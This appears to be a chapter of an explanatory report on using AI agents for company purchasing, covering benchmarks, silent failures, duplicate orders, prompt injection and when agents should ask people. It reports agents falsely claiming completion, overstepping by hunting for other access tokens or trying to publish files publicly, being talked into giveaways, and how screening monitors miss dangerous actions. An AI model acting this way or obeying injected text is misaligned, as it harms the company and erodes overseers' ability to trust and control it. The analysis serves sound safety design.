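Researchers have found the same pattern in agents that write software. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 runs. In these failures, the program passed its tests but lacked a security measure. Omissions at one stage carried over into later ones. The tasks focused on security, so that rate is a poor guide to failures in purchasing, but a purchase also passes each step's output to the next.

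### How agents score on long office tasks

The published test closest to the equipment buyer's work is ERP-Bench, which Rana and Ivanov introduced in *Anchor* (2026). It has 300 procurement and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a widely used system for running a company's purchasing, stock and production. Ten practitioners with at least five years' experience helped design the tasks. An agent might have to fill several customers' orders from stock and from suppliers, at the lowest cost and before each deadline. Some of the rules are in the instruction and others in notes on the supplier records, as they might be in a real company. Ordinary software then checks the final records.

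In 15,000 attempts, agents followed all the rules 25.9% of the time and reached the best possible result 17.4% of the time. When they followed the rules, their decisions scored an average of 93.4 out of 100 for closeness to the best result. They failed mostly by breaking an explicit rule, such as a deadline or a restriction on suppliers, and much less often by paying slightly too much.

The 25.9% is an average over strong and weak models, some of which had to work by clicking on screenshots. Agents that used Odoo's programming interface did better, solving 70.5% of the easy tasks and 22.3% of the hard ones in at least one of five attempts, although a company gets only one attempt at each order. GPT-5.5 cost $5.28 per task through the programming interface and $17.65 through the web pages.

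Scores have risen quickly since those tests in the spring. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes a benchmark from Zapier, a company that connects web applications. Its tasks cover six departments, including sales and finance, and use 47 simulated applications. The agent gets one instruction, works to the end without asking questions, and earns no credit for a partly correct result. In April, the best model completed 9.9% of the tasks. In November, the score table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4% for Fable 5.2. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* has reached version 1.0.6, so the scores may not be strictly comparable, but changes to the test are unlikely to explain a fivefold increase.

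The Remote Labor Index, a more general measure, tests how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In the same November table, Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, the highest score, compared with 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Because freelance projects are one-off jobs, the index is better evidence of how varied an agent's work can be than of how reliably it repeats one process.

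Specialised agents may have an advantage on financial work. In *FORCE-Bench* (2026), an agent built for finance had an accuracy of 0.77, against 0.67 for GPT-5.5 and 0.56 for Claude Opus 4.7. However, both general models ran at low reasoning effort, so the comparison favours the specialised agent.

The evidence on longer tasks is mixed. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) grouped office tasks by how long they took people, and found that scores fell as the tasks got longer, more so for models than for people. The grading was harsh on both, however. The best model scored above 50 on 14% of the tasks, while people did so on only 21% and scored zero on 29%.

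In *StoreBench* (2026), by contrast, four models scored about 0.97 for running a simulated store for 365 days, while a reference strategy scored 0.764. The same models had scored much lower on shorter tasks. The year-long version may have been easier because it had no scripted shocks, but it also used different software around the models, which could also explain the higher scores.

The 53.9% score on AutomationBench is what an agent would get on a twelve-step task if it were right 95% of the time at each step, as in the last row of the table above. Zapier deliberately made these tasks hard, with irrelevant records, misleading names and policies that override one another. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 97%. At that rate, six in 200 purchases would still be faulty. An order for a familiar machine from a regular supplier resembles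 the simple tasks, while one with an expired certificate and two policy exceptions resembles the hard ones.

Neither AutomationBench nor ERP-Bench lets the agent ask a person for help, so an agent with an inbox could do better than its score. But Rana and Ivanov acknowledge that their instructions are more explicit than many real requests. An average score also doesn't show which tasks will fail. In April, the two best models on AutomationBench had nearly equal scores, yet Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus solved. A company can learn more about its own error rate from testing the agent on 50 of last year's purchases, with known correct results, than from any of these benchmarks.

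### Failures that leave the run looking complete

Some failures, such as an expired password, stop the run and put an item under "Errors". This delays the work, but somebody finds out. In a silent failure, the run finishes with a wrong result, and the purchase appears under "Completed" with the correct ones.

Silent failures can be more common than visible ones. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studied agents that handle airline bookings under a written policy and found that 78% of their failures left the database wrong without any error message. The booking software carried out every correctly formatted request, including the cancellation of a ticket that the policy made non-refundable, so only the agent's reading of the policy could prevent a violation. A purchasing system that accepts an order from an unapproved supplier has the same weakness. As with spending limits, the remedy is to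 build the rule into the system.

The agent may also report success when it has failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that, among agents that announce when they have finished, false claims of completion made up 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, a test that uses simulated personal apps.

An agent can also fail because a tool gives it a wrong number in the right format. For example, a price service might return the price of one filter when the agent asked about a box of ten. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents with such tools, and the agents gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time. Attaching a warning to the suspect number barely helped. Many agents mentioned the warning and reported lower confidence, but still used the number. When the prompt explicitly allowed the answer "cannot be determined", wrong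 answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2%. When the surrounding software withheld the number, wrong answers fell to 1.7%.

When the check withholds a price, the run stops instead of continuing with a price that may be wrong. The equipment buyer gets another item in the inbox and still needs the correct price. For an $8,000 order, that is better than an error nobody notices, provided the check doesn't reject too many correct prices.

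Testing in advance catches fewer of these failures than a company might expect. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examined eight weeks of failures in one agent system in daily use, which had thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks. These tests and checks prevented none of the new kinds of failure, although they stopped 87% from happening again. The longest-lasting failures arose between simple parts that each worked correctly. In purchasing, for example, one system might store prices before tax while another treats them as including tax. In one kind of failure specific to language models, the agent turned faulty data into a fluent report about a crisis that did not exist.

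Correcting an agent can introduce new errors. *ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the Canadian bank BMO that audits the financial documents in mortgage applications. It tended to miss unusual cases and to invent values that were not in the documents. When the bank's staff correct such an agent by rewriting its instructions, overall accuracy can rise while one type of case gets worse, and a later change can bring back an error that an earlier one had fixed. BMO's system therefore tests each revision on every category separately and on a sample of old cases. A company that changes its equipment-buying agent's instructions after a bad order needs a similar test, because a change that corrects orders for laser cutters may cause errors in orders for monitors.

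### Outdated facts and duplicate orders

A price or a stock level can go out of date while a run waits for an answer, and other facts can go out of date later in the run. In the Monday purchase, the payment came six days after the order. If the agent screened the supplier against the sanctions lists on Wednesday, that check was eight days old when the agent scheduled the payment, and a government could have added the supplier to its list since then.

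The agent should therefore repeat each check just before the step that depends on it, not only when the run resumes. It should check the price, stock and budget before sending the order, the supplier's bank details before scheduling the payment, and the sanctions lists before both. Repeating a check takes seconds, but if something has changed, it is harder to decide what to do with the delegator's earlier answer. If the cheapest supplier renewed its insurance certificate on Thursday, the reason for choosing the second-cheapest no longer applies, and the delegator may want to choose again.

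Some runs never properly resume. In *OptionWorld* (2026), which tests agents as long-term personal assistants, an agent hit a temporary obstacle and did not return to a consultation, although it had time before the deadline on day 22. Agents also mistook their own explanations for facts, so their memory could preserve a mistake. For example, an agent buying equipment might find a supplier's website down, note that the supplier is unavailable, and never try again. An agent can also stop too early. In one of its nine attempts at *StoreBench*, a GPT model declared the store complete on day 185 of 365. A timer outside the agent can catch both problems by flagging any purchase that has no delivery date or hasn't progressed for three days.

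Restarts create the opposite risk of doing the same thing twice. The agent sends an order and records that it has sent it in two separate steps. If the server crashes between them, the saved state still shows the order as unsent. When the agent resumes, it follows its instructions correctly and orders a second machine. Recording the order first doesn't solve the problem, because a crash between the steps then leaves an order recorded as sent that the supplier never received.

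The usual solution is to give each order a unique number before the first attempt and save that number with the run. After a restart, the agent sends the same number, and the purchasing system rejects the duplicate order. This works only if the receiving system checks the number. A supplier who takes orders by email may treat the second message as a request for another machine. With such suppliers, the agent should search its sent messages before it tries again, and ask the supplier if it is still unsure.

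Matching the invoice to its order at step 11 won't necessarily reveal a duplicate order, because two orders can lead to two deliveries and two invoices, each matching its own order. The company needs a separate check for two orders from the same request.

### How suppliers and strangers can steer a run

An agent has to read what suppliers send it. Its language model receives the company's instructions and the supplier's document as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing text in a document or message so that the agent mistakes it for an instruction. The text could be in a quote, an invoice or the answers to a supplier questionnaire, perhaps in white letters that no human reader would notice. The attacker might use it to try to make the agent prefer one supplier or send the payment to a different account.

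In 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw called EchoLeak in its 365 Copilot assistant. Researchers at the security company Aim Security had found that Copilot could read an outsider's email while answering an employee's question and treat part of the email as an instruction. Because Copilot could also read the employer's internal files, the email could have made it leak confidential information without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

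Microsoft researchers have also measured how well agents resist manipulation when they buy things. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulated a market where some agents represented customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors. Some businesses made false claims in their descriptions, such as invented awards, fake reviews and warnings about competitors, and others used prompt injection.

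The stronger models mostly resisted these tactics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most, but the strongest injection raised its average number of payments to the dishonest restaurant to 1.6 out of a possible 3. Injected text often redirected all the payments made by GPT-4o and two small open models. The two small models also paid more to businesses with fake awards or reviews.

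A model that resists deception can still make poor purchases. Every model strongly favoured the first offer, taking it at least 60% of the time. GPT-4.1 was the most balanced, but when choosing contractors it still took the first offer 60% of the time and the third only 13.3%. Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. Favouring the first offer does no harm if all the offers are equally good, but the agents also struggled when the options differed. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, the customers' total benefit (the value of what they received minus the price) fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Sonnet 4.

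All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released better ones. The stronger models resisted injection better, but their preference for the first offer was not clearly weaker. A company doesn't have to wait for a better model to fix this. At step 4, the purchasing software can hold the quotes until all three have arrived or the deadline has passed, then show them to the agent in random order, so that a supplier gains nothing from a fast automatic reply.

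### A shop that customers could talk into anything

People can persuade an agent with open requests, without using hidden text. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of the company's model Claude ran a small shop for employees, and many of them tried to get a bargain by asking for one.

The first phase used Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the equipment in the San Francisco office was a fridge, some baskets and a checkout tablet. Anthropic reported that the agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual products but lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It turned down a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. Employees also talked it into many discounts. When one employee questioned the discounts, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes,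 but it brought them back within days.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It also gave the agent a web browser, a system for tracking customers and a display of what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that made the agent look up prices and delivery times before quoting a customer. Because the models, tools and procedures all changed, the result doesn't show how much the newer models contributed.

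Anthropic also added a second agent as the shop's chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The new agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic noted that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots, so the second agent was a weaker check on the first.

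The two agents were also ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked an agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all the shop's stock.

The shop was a harsher test than most purchasing departments would be, because its customers were trying to break it for fun. It was also safer, because the agent in the second phase could not pay for purchases itself and had to go through a person. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems arose because the model was trained to be helpful, which made it act like a friend who wants to be nice. In the equipment buyer's case, a supplier would be the one asking for a favour, and might say it has had a difficult year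 and needs to add 10% to the quote.

### Which steps the company can undo

The harm from all these failures depends on whether the company can reverse them. Repeating a step that only reads or compares information does almost no harm. To correct a step that affects people outside the company, the company needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets the effect of the old one.

| What the agent has done | Compensating action | What may remain |
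|---|---|---|
| Asked suppliers for quotes | Withdraw the request | Suppliers know what the company plans to buy |
| Sent the order | Cancel it | A cancellation fee, or a refusal if the machine has shipped |
| Accepted the delivery | Return the machine | Freight costs and a restocking fee |
| Scheduled the payment | Cancel it before the bank sends it | A late payment, if the invoice was genuine |
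| Paid the supplier | Ask for the money back | The whole loss, if the recipient refuses or has disappeared |

Most of these actions depend on someone else's consent. An honest supplier will usually take back a machine the agent ordered by mistake, though it might charge 15%, or $1,200 on an $8,000 order. If the company had to return ten of its 23 faulty purchases each month, it would pay $12,000 in monthly fees. A fraudster who has received a payment through false bank details will not return it, and the bank may be unable to recover it. Some effects have no compensating action. Refunding a payment doesn't undo a breach of sanctions, and a supplier that has seen a confidential budget will still know what it contains.

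A compensating action can also be incomplete. *OptionWorld* includes a case where a hardship letter pauses a loan instalment, but the bank still schedules the full debit. Similarly, the equipment buyer could cancel an order in the purchasing system and leave the payment scheduled in the accounting system. It is usually safest to undo the steps in reverse order, starting with the payment, then the delivery and the order, and releasing the budget last. After each action, the agent should check the record to confirm that the change took effect.

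Tests of agents rarely cover these failures. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of the research, found much weaker evidence that agents can recover from mistakes than that they can act in more places. Researchers often evaluate recovery in environments they can reset, but a company can't reset its dealings with suppliers.

Delaying an action is often easier than correcting it later with a compensating action. The purchasing system could hold every order for two hours before sending it, and the accounting system could release payments only once a day. Until an order is sent, cancelling it takes one click and needs nobody's consent. The delay helps only if something checks for errors in that time, such as software that compares the order with the original request and searches for duplicates. A two-hour hold would add little to a purchase that already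 takes ten days.

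## Deciding when the agent should stop and ask

Software can check a held order for duplicates and wrong amounts, but some questions need a person. The company could send a reviewer all 200 orders a month, none of them, or only the risky ones. To send only the risky ones, it needs triggers that stop a run at the right moment and a way to judge whether each stop is worthwhile.

### What can stop a run

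The simplest trigger is a fixed rule about facts that ordinary software can check. The purchasing system might stop every order above $10,000, every order to a supplier the company has never used, and every payment, because payments are hard to reverse. Safin and Balta call this a checkpoint. It happens at a set step however good the agent's work looks, so an auditor knows in advance where reviews will happen. OpenAI uses a checkpoint for purchases that dots make through Wallet, its payment service. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the user sees the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the payment with a biometric check such as a face scan. But a fixed rule covers only what its author foresaw, and it stops many orders that have nothing wrong with them.

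A second trigger is the agent's uncertainty. The agent might stop because two documents give different voltages for the same machine, or because a request falls outside what it may decide. Safin and Balta recommend this trigger for work where the agent is reliable on some inputs but not others, and nobody can list the difficult ones beforehand. They warn that people lose trust in an agent that asks too often or too vaguely.

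A second model can also screen the agent's actions and stop the ones that look wrong. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, call this "probabilistic policy enforcement" because a model, unlike a comparison of two numbers, can misjudge an action. They would leave permissions and spending limits to ordinary software and use models for tasks such as spotting prompt injections. In their design, every action passes through a layer of software that can allow it, block it, alter it or pause it for a person. They ran a prototype 50 times on each of three example applications, but a script approved every request for review. The runs therefore show that software can intercept the right actions, but not whether a real reviewer would have made good decisions about them.

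Software can sometimes stop an agent without asking a person what to do. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists six ways to interrupt an agent: pause it, escalate to a person, narrow its permissions, modify its action, defer the action until some condition holds, or roll back what the agent has done. If a supplier's insurance certificate has expired, for example, the software could defer the order until a new one arrives, without anyone having to open the inbox. Tallam also wants rules that take earlier steps into account. An agent that has read a confidential document might lose the right to send anything outside the company for the rest of that run, even though reading and sending would each be harmless alone. Tallam has tested the core of this system, but not with a live agent.

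Finally, an error or a timeout can stop a run even if the agent has noticed nothing unusual.

### What a question costs and what it saves

Suppose the agent is about to send an order. Let *p* be the probability that the order is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong order goes out, and *c* the cost of asking a reviewer. Let *d* be the reviewer's detection rate, the share of wrong orders that the reviewer notices.

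If the agent proceeds without asking, the average cost is *pL*. If it asks, the company always pays *c*, and the reviewer still misses a share 1 − *d* of the wrong orders, so the average cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Asking is cheaper when

*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *pdL* > *c*.

The term *pdL* is the average loss that the reviewer prevents. The agent should therefore ask when *p* is greater than *c*/(*dL*).

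For the equipment buyer, the table assumes *c* is $40, which might be half an hour of a clerk's time at $50 an hour plus $15 for the delay. It shows how likely an error has to be before asking is worth that cost.

| Loss if the order is wrong | Reviewer catches 50% | Reviewer catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| $1,200 (the fee for returning the machine) | 6.7% | 3.7% |
| $8,000 (the whole price) | 1% | 0.56% |
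| $80,000 (a much larger order) | 0.1% | 0.056% |

An agent that gets each of the eight steps before the order right 99% of the time makes at least one error in 7.7% of purchases. Most of these errors would be minor, but if one in ten would cost the company the whole $8,000, *p* is 0.77%, which lies between the two thresholds in the middle row. Asking about all 200 orders would cost $8,000 a month. A reviewer who caught half of the serious errors would save about $6,200 a month, less than the reviews cost, while one who caught 90% would save about $11,100.

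The company can do better by asking only about the riskier orders. Suppose 20 of the 200 orders go to new suppliers and each have a 5% chance of a serious error, while the other 180 each have a 0.3% chance. The average is still 0.77%. Asking about the 20 costs $800 and saves $4,000, even if the reviewer catches only half the errors. Asking about the other 180 costs $7,200 and saves about $2,200. Stopping only the orders to new suppliers would give about two thirds of the savings for a tenth of the cost of asking about all 200.

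These calculations depend on several assumptions, including that a reviewer who notices a fault prevents the whole loss and that the reviewer never stops a good order. If the reviewer wrongly stopped 2% of good orders, at a cost of $200 each, the 1% threshold would rise only to about 1.1%. An overcautious reviewer who stopped 20% would raise it to about 2%.

The rule also treats a hundred losses of $8,000 as equal to one loss of $800,000. If a small company could not survive the large loss, its agent should ask at a lower probability than the formula gives. Some checks, such as sanctions checks, are required even when the expected fine for skipping them is below $40.

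Finally, the formula treats *c* and *d* as fixed, but a reviewer who receives more questions may read each one less carefully. An extra question can then make all the others less useful, and *c* doesn't include that effect.

### Chow's reject rule and Horvitz's scheduling assistant

The basic idea is much older than language models. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow studied machines that read printed characters and can either name a character or reject it, for example by passing it to a person. Chow showed that the best policy is to reject a character when the probability of misreading it exceeds a fixed threshold. If a correct reading costs nothing, that threshold is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error.

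This is the equipment buyer's rule with a perfect reviewer. When *d* is 1, the threshold for an $8,000 order is $40 divided by $8,000, or 0.5%. An imperfect reviewer raises the threshold because each question gives less protection.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft applied similar reasoning to office software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program LookOut read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in the middle, and began scheduling if it was high. The two thresholds depended on how much the user would gain from help and how much an unwanted action or question would annoy them.

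Horvitz also designed LookOut to time its offers of help. It learned how long a user usually spent reading a message and waited about that long before offering. An inbox solves part of the timing problem, since a question can wait there until the reviewer has time. But the run may then stall for two days over something the delegator could have settled in ten seconds at the start. An agent that looks for unclear points before step 1, and asks about all of them together, interrupts the delegator once instead of several times.

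### When the agent doesn't know that it is wrong

The cost rule needs a value for *p*. The agent can supply one, but this works only if the agent is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated agent gives each of 100 orders a 5% chance of being wrong, about five of them will be wrong.

Poor calibration is expensive. Suppose the agent puts the chance of error at 0.5% for every order when it is really 3%. With a threshold of 1%, it never asks. Each order then costs an average of $240 in errors, whereas asking would have cut the average cost to $160, including $40 for the reviewer. At 200 orders a month, the company loses an extra $16,000 a month.

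Training a model to be a helpful assistant can make its confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) showed that the model's confidence on a multiple-choice exam matched its accuracy closely before this training and much less closely afterwards. GPT-4 is old, and multiple-choice answers are easier to score than purchases, but the result is a good reason to check how well an agent's confidence matches its accuracy before relying on it.

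A company can check the agent's calibration by comparing its estimates with what happened, but small probabilities take a lot of data to verify. If 1% of orders are wrong, a test on 50 past purchases will most likely contain no errors. The company would need about 300 orders without an error, or six weeks of purchases, to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. The agent can also be well calibrated on average but not where it matters, for example if it is too cautious about regular suppliers and too confident about new ones.

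Another method is to have the agent read the same quote five times and stop if the answers differ. This catches random errors, but not a misunderstanding that the agent repeats every time, such as reading a price per unit as a price per box.

Errors are hardest to catch this way when the agent has no reason for doubt. In the earlier invoice example, the company had lowered its review limit from $50,000 to $25,000, but the agent's procedure still used the old limit. The agent could follow that procedure perfectly and be rightly confident that it had, but nobody had told it to consider whether the limit was still correct. Lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.5% would make little difference, because the agent's estimate of *p* would be close to zero either way.

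A fixed $25,000 limit in the purchasing system would still stop the invoice. The agent's uncertainty is more useful for cases nobody thought to write a rule about, such as a contradictory quote.

### Missed questions and needless ones

Agents often miss questions they should ask, and they also ask unnecessary ones. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues removed details from descriptions of software bugs and gave agents a simulated user who knew the missing facts. The agents did better when they asked, but they tended not to ask unless the instructions encouraged it. They also had trouble telling incomplete descriptions from complete ones. An agent may also need explicit permission to say it doesn't know. In the earlier tests with faulty tools, wrong answers fell sharply once the prompt allowed the answer "cannot be determined".

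Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log in which Claude Code, its coding agent, should have asked before acting. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have belonged to somebody else. In another incident, the agent got a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens, which could have been meant for a different task. A purchasing agent would make the first mistake if a delegator asked for "the usual filters" and it ordered the product with the closest name.

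Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager. The agent understands the goal and tries to help, but takes a step the user hasn't authorised. Telling the agent to ask when it is unsure may not prevent this, because it can be confident about how to reach the goal while wrongly believing it has permission.

A needless question can waste hours. Willison (2026) quotes a complaint that the software developer Theo Browne sent to OpenAI while testing a model before its release. Browne had asked the model to make a new video game level. Two hours later, he found that it had stopped to ask which of two file names another part of the system was using for its video clips.

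Under the cost rule, the agent had two reasons not to ask Browne. A wrong file name is easy to correct, so *L* was small. Browne also didn't know the right answer, so *d* was zero, and asking is never worthwhile when *d* is zero, however large the loss. The agent should have looked up the answer, or picked a name and recorded its choice. Likewise, a purchasing agent with a question about an invoice format should ask the supplier, who knows the answer, rather than the delegator.

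Too many questions can also lead users to turn them off. Claude Code's default mode used to ask for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. It also reported that 62% of users had at some point turned off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

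OpenAI saw the same thing with its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside the company had allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. One user had given Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with the safeguards off.

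Even with a 97% approval rate, the prompts would be working perfectly if the 3% of actions that users stopped were exactly the harmful ones. By contrast, Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. People may find a plan easier to judge than a single command, and they see far fewer plans than commands. The equipment buyer could therefore ask the delegator to approve a shortlist and a maximum price before it contacts suppliers, which might make several later questions unnecessary.

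### Tuning an agent to escalate less

Companies have good reason to reduce needless questions, but they can overdo it. At BMO, for example, when staff correct the mortgage-document agent, the bank's ESCROW system turns their comments into test cases, and a language model proposes changes to the agent's written instructions. One category of test case includes both goals that the agent "escalated, refused, or halted on" when the policy offered a way to reach them and unusual cases that the policy doesn't cover.

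For this category, Shu and colleagues tell the model to push the agent towards finishing. The new instructions should list every permitted way to reach the goal and tell the agent to try them in the prescribed order, escalating only the part that none of them can solve. For another category, cases where the agent invented a value, the guidance is instead to have the agent ask or verify when a value has no source.

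The agent improved in both categories on test cases that the system had not used for tuning. It passed none of the 70 unusual or halted cases before any corrections, 42.9% after human experts edited its instructions, and 62.9% after ESCROW revised them. For invented values, it passed 4.3% before corrections, 65.7% after the experts' edits, and 91.4% after ESCROW's revisions. A case counted as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded, so these rates are higher than a bank would get from a single attempt.

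Shu and colleagues measure correct results and running costs, but they don't report how often the agent escalated before and after tuning, or whether any of the questions it stopped asking had been necessary. An agent can score higher by solving more cases itself and still fail to stop in a rare case where it should.

Feedback may also push the company toward tuning the agent to ask fewer questions. Reviewers complain immediately about a needless question, but nobody complains about a missed one until somebody finds the bad result, which may take months. If the company revises its agent after every batch of complaints, it will mostly be responding to complaints about asking too much.

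Telling the agent to try every permitted route creates a further risk in purchasing, because after the system refuses a large order, the agent may treat splitting it into smaller ones as a permitted route.

ESCROW tests each category of cases separately, which offers a way to keep an agent from acting when it should ask. It rejects a revision if any category's pass rate falls more than 5% below its starting level. A company could add a category of cases where the correct result is to stop and ask, such as 30 past purchases in which a buyer rightly consulted a manager. If a revision stopped the agent from asking in those cases, ESCROW would then reject it before the agent used it on a real order.

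### A second model in place of the reviewer

Anthropic introduced auto mode to reduce the number of approval prompts. In this mode, a screening model takes over most approvals from the user. Actions that only read information skip screening, as do changes to files within the project, because the user can review and undo those changes later. The model screens all other actions before they happen.

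The screening model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from it so that they can't lead it to approve a bad action. Anthropic also hides the web pages, files and other results the agent has read, because they may contain a prompt injection. A separate check scans that material before it reaches the agent and adds a warning if the material looks like an attack.

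The screening has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block an action, the second stage considers the same information again and reasons through it before deciding. Anthropic measured both kinds of error:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all of the false alarms but lets more bad actions through, so it helps only when bad actions are rare enough. Suppose the equipment buyer had a screening model with these error rates, and every block went to a reviewer who always decided correctly, at $40 per review. Suppose also that each bad action that got through lost the company $8,000. The second stage would then save money only if fewer than about 4 actions in 1,000 were bad. Above that rate, the company would do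 better to skip the second stage and accept the false alarms. False alarms matter less in auto mode, because the agent usually only has to make one more attempt after a block.

The 17% comes from only 52 real actions, of which the system missed about nine, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screening model had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history. A purchasing agent's screening model could make the same mistake by treating "sort out new monitors for Leeds" as approval of an order.

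When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system asks the user. Anthropic gives an example from its own offices in which Claude Code failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a direct comparison of auto mode with human reviewers. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. If the equipment buyer's reviewer caught errors at the same rate as the testers, asking about an $8,000 order would be worth the cost only when the chance of error was above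 3.7%.

The testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, or about 5%, so adding these reviewers after the screening model would have caught very little more. At a 5% detection rate, asking about an $8,000 order is worthwhile only if the chance of error is at least about 10%.

These testers worked in an artificial environment on projects that weren't their own, and they would have faced no consequences if a database had disappeared. A purchasing clerk responsible for a budget may well be more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its product beats manual approval. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these objections to explain easily, at least for commands as obviously dangerous as those in the test.

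Anthropic's figures from real use point the same way but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic also commissioned a test by Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the success rate was only 0.09% when Claude models ran with no permission checks, so most of the protection in that test came from the models themselves.

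In OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex, a separate agent reviews Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it can do little damage. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

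| | Auto mode for Claude Code | Auto-review for Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What goes to the second model | Most actions other than reading and editing project files | Requests to act outside the sandbox |
| Acceptable actions refused | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions | About 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |

The last row doesn't show that OpenAI's system is better, because artificial cases may be easier to recognise than real ones. Anthropic's miss rate also fell, to 5.7%, on artificial attempts to leak data. Results also depend heavily on which cases a tester picks. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% across 128 ambiguous situations, partly because the agent could make risky changes by editing files that auto mode doesn't screen.

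Dots have an automatic review too, and OpenAI's *Introducing dots* lists action review among the ways users stay in control. But the error rates above are for Codex and may not apply to a dot that sends emails and buys things. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security even for code. Testers misled it into approving commands, and it may not notice a model that hides its intentions behind a harmless-looking request.

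A mistaken purchase is also harder to spot than a command that deletes a database, because an order for the wrong laser cutter looks just like an order for the right one. A screening model of Anthropic's kind would be given the delegator's request and the agent's $9,500 order, but not the supplier's $8,000 quote, because it isn't shown what the agent reads while working. Anthropic accepts a similar gap in its own system, which can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a search or made it up. The equipment buyer would need ordinary software to compare the order with the quote, and could use the screening model to judge whether the delegator had authorised an order at all.

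Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For the company, ordering from a new supplier or paying into a new bank account would be in the same category.

### When nobody answers

Asking protects the company only if somebody replies. If the agent asks 40 questions a month and one in ten goes unanswered, four purchases will stall each month. The company should decide in advance how to handle them, because the agent may otherwise proceed without an answer.

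Waiting is the most cautious option. In the system that Luo and Leon-Garcia describe, an action that needs approval stays paused until a person decides. This suits a payment to changed bank details, where a late fee is much better than sending $8,000 to a fraudster. It suits an order less well, because the quote may expire while the workshop goes without its machine.

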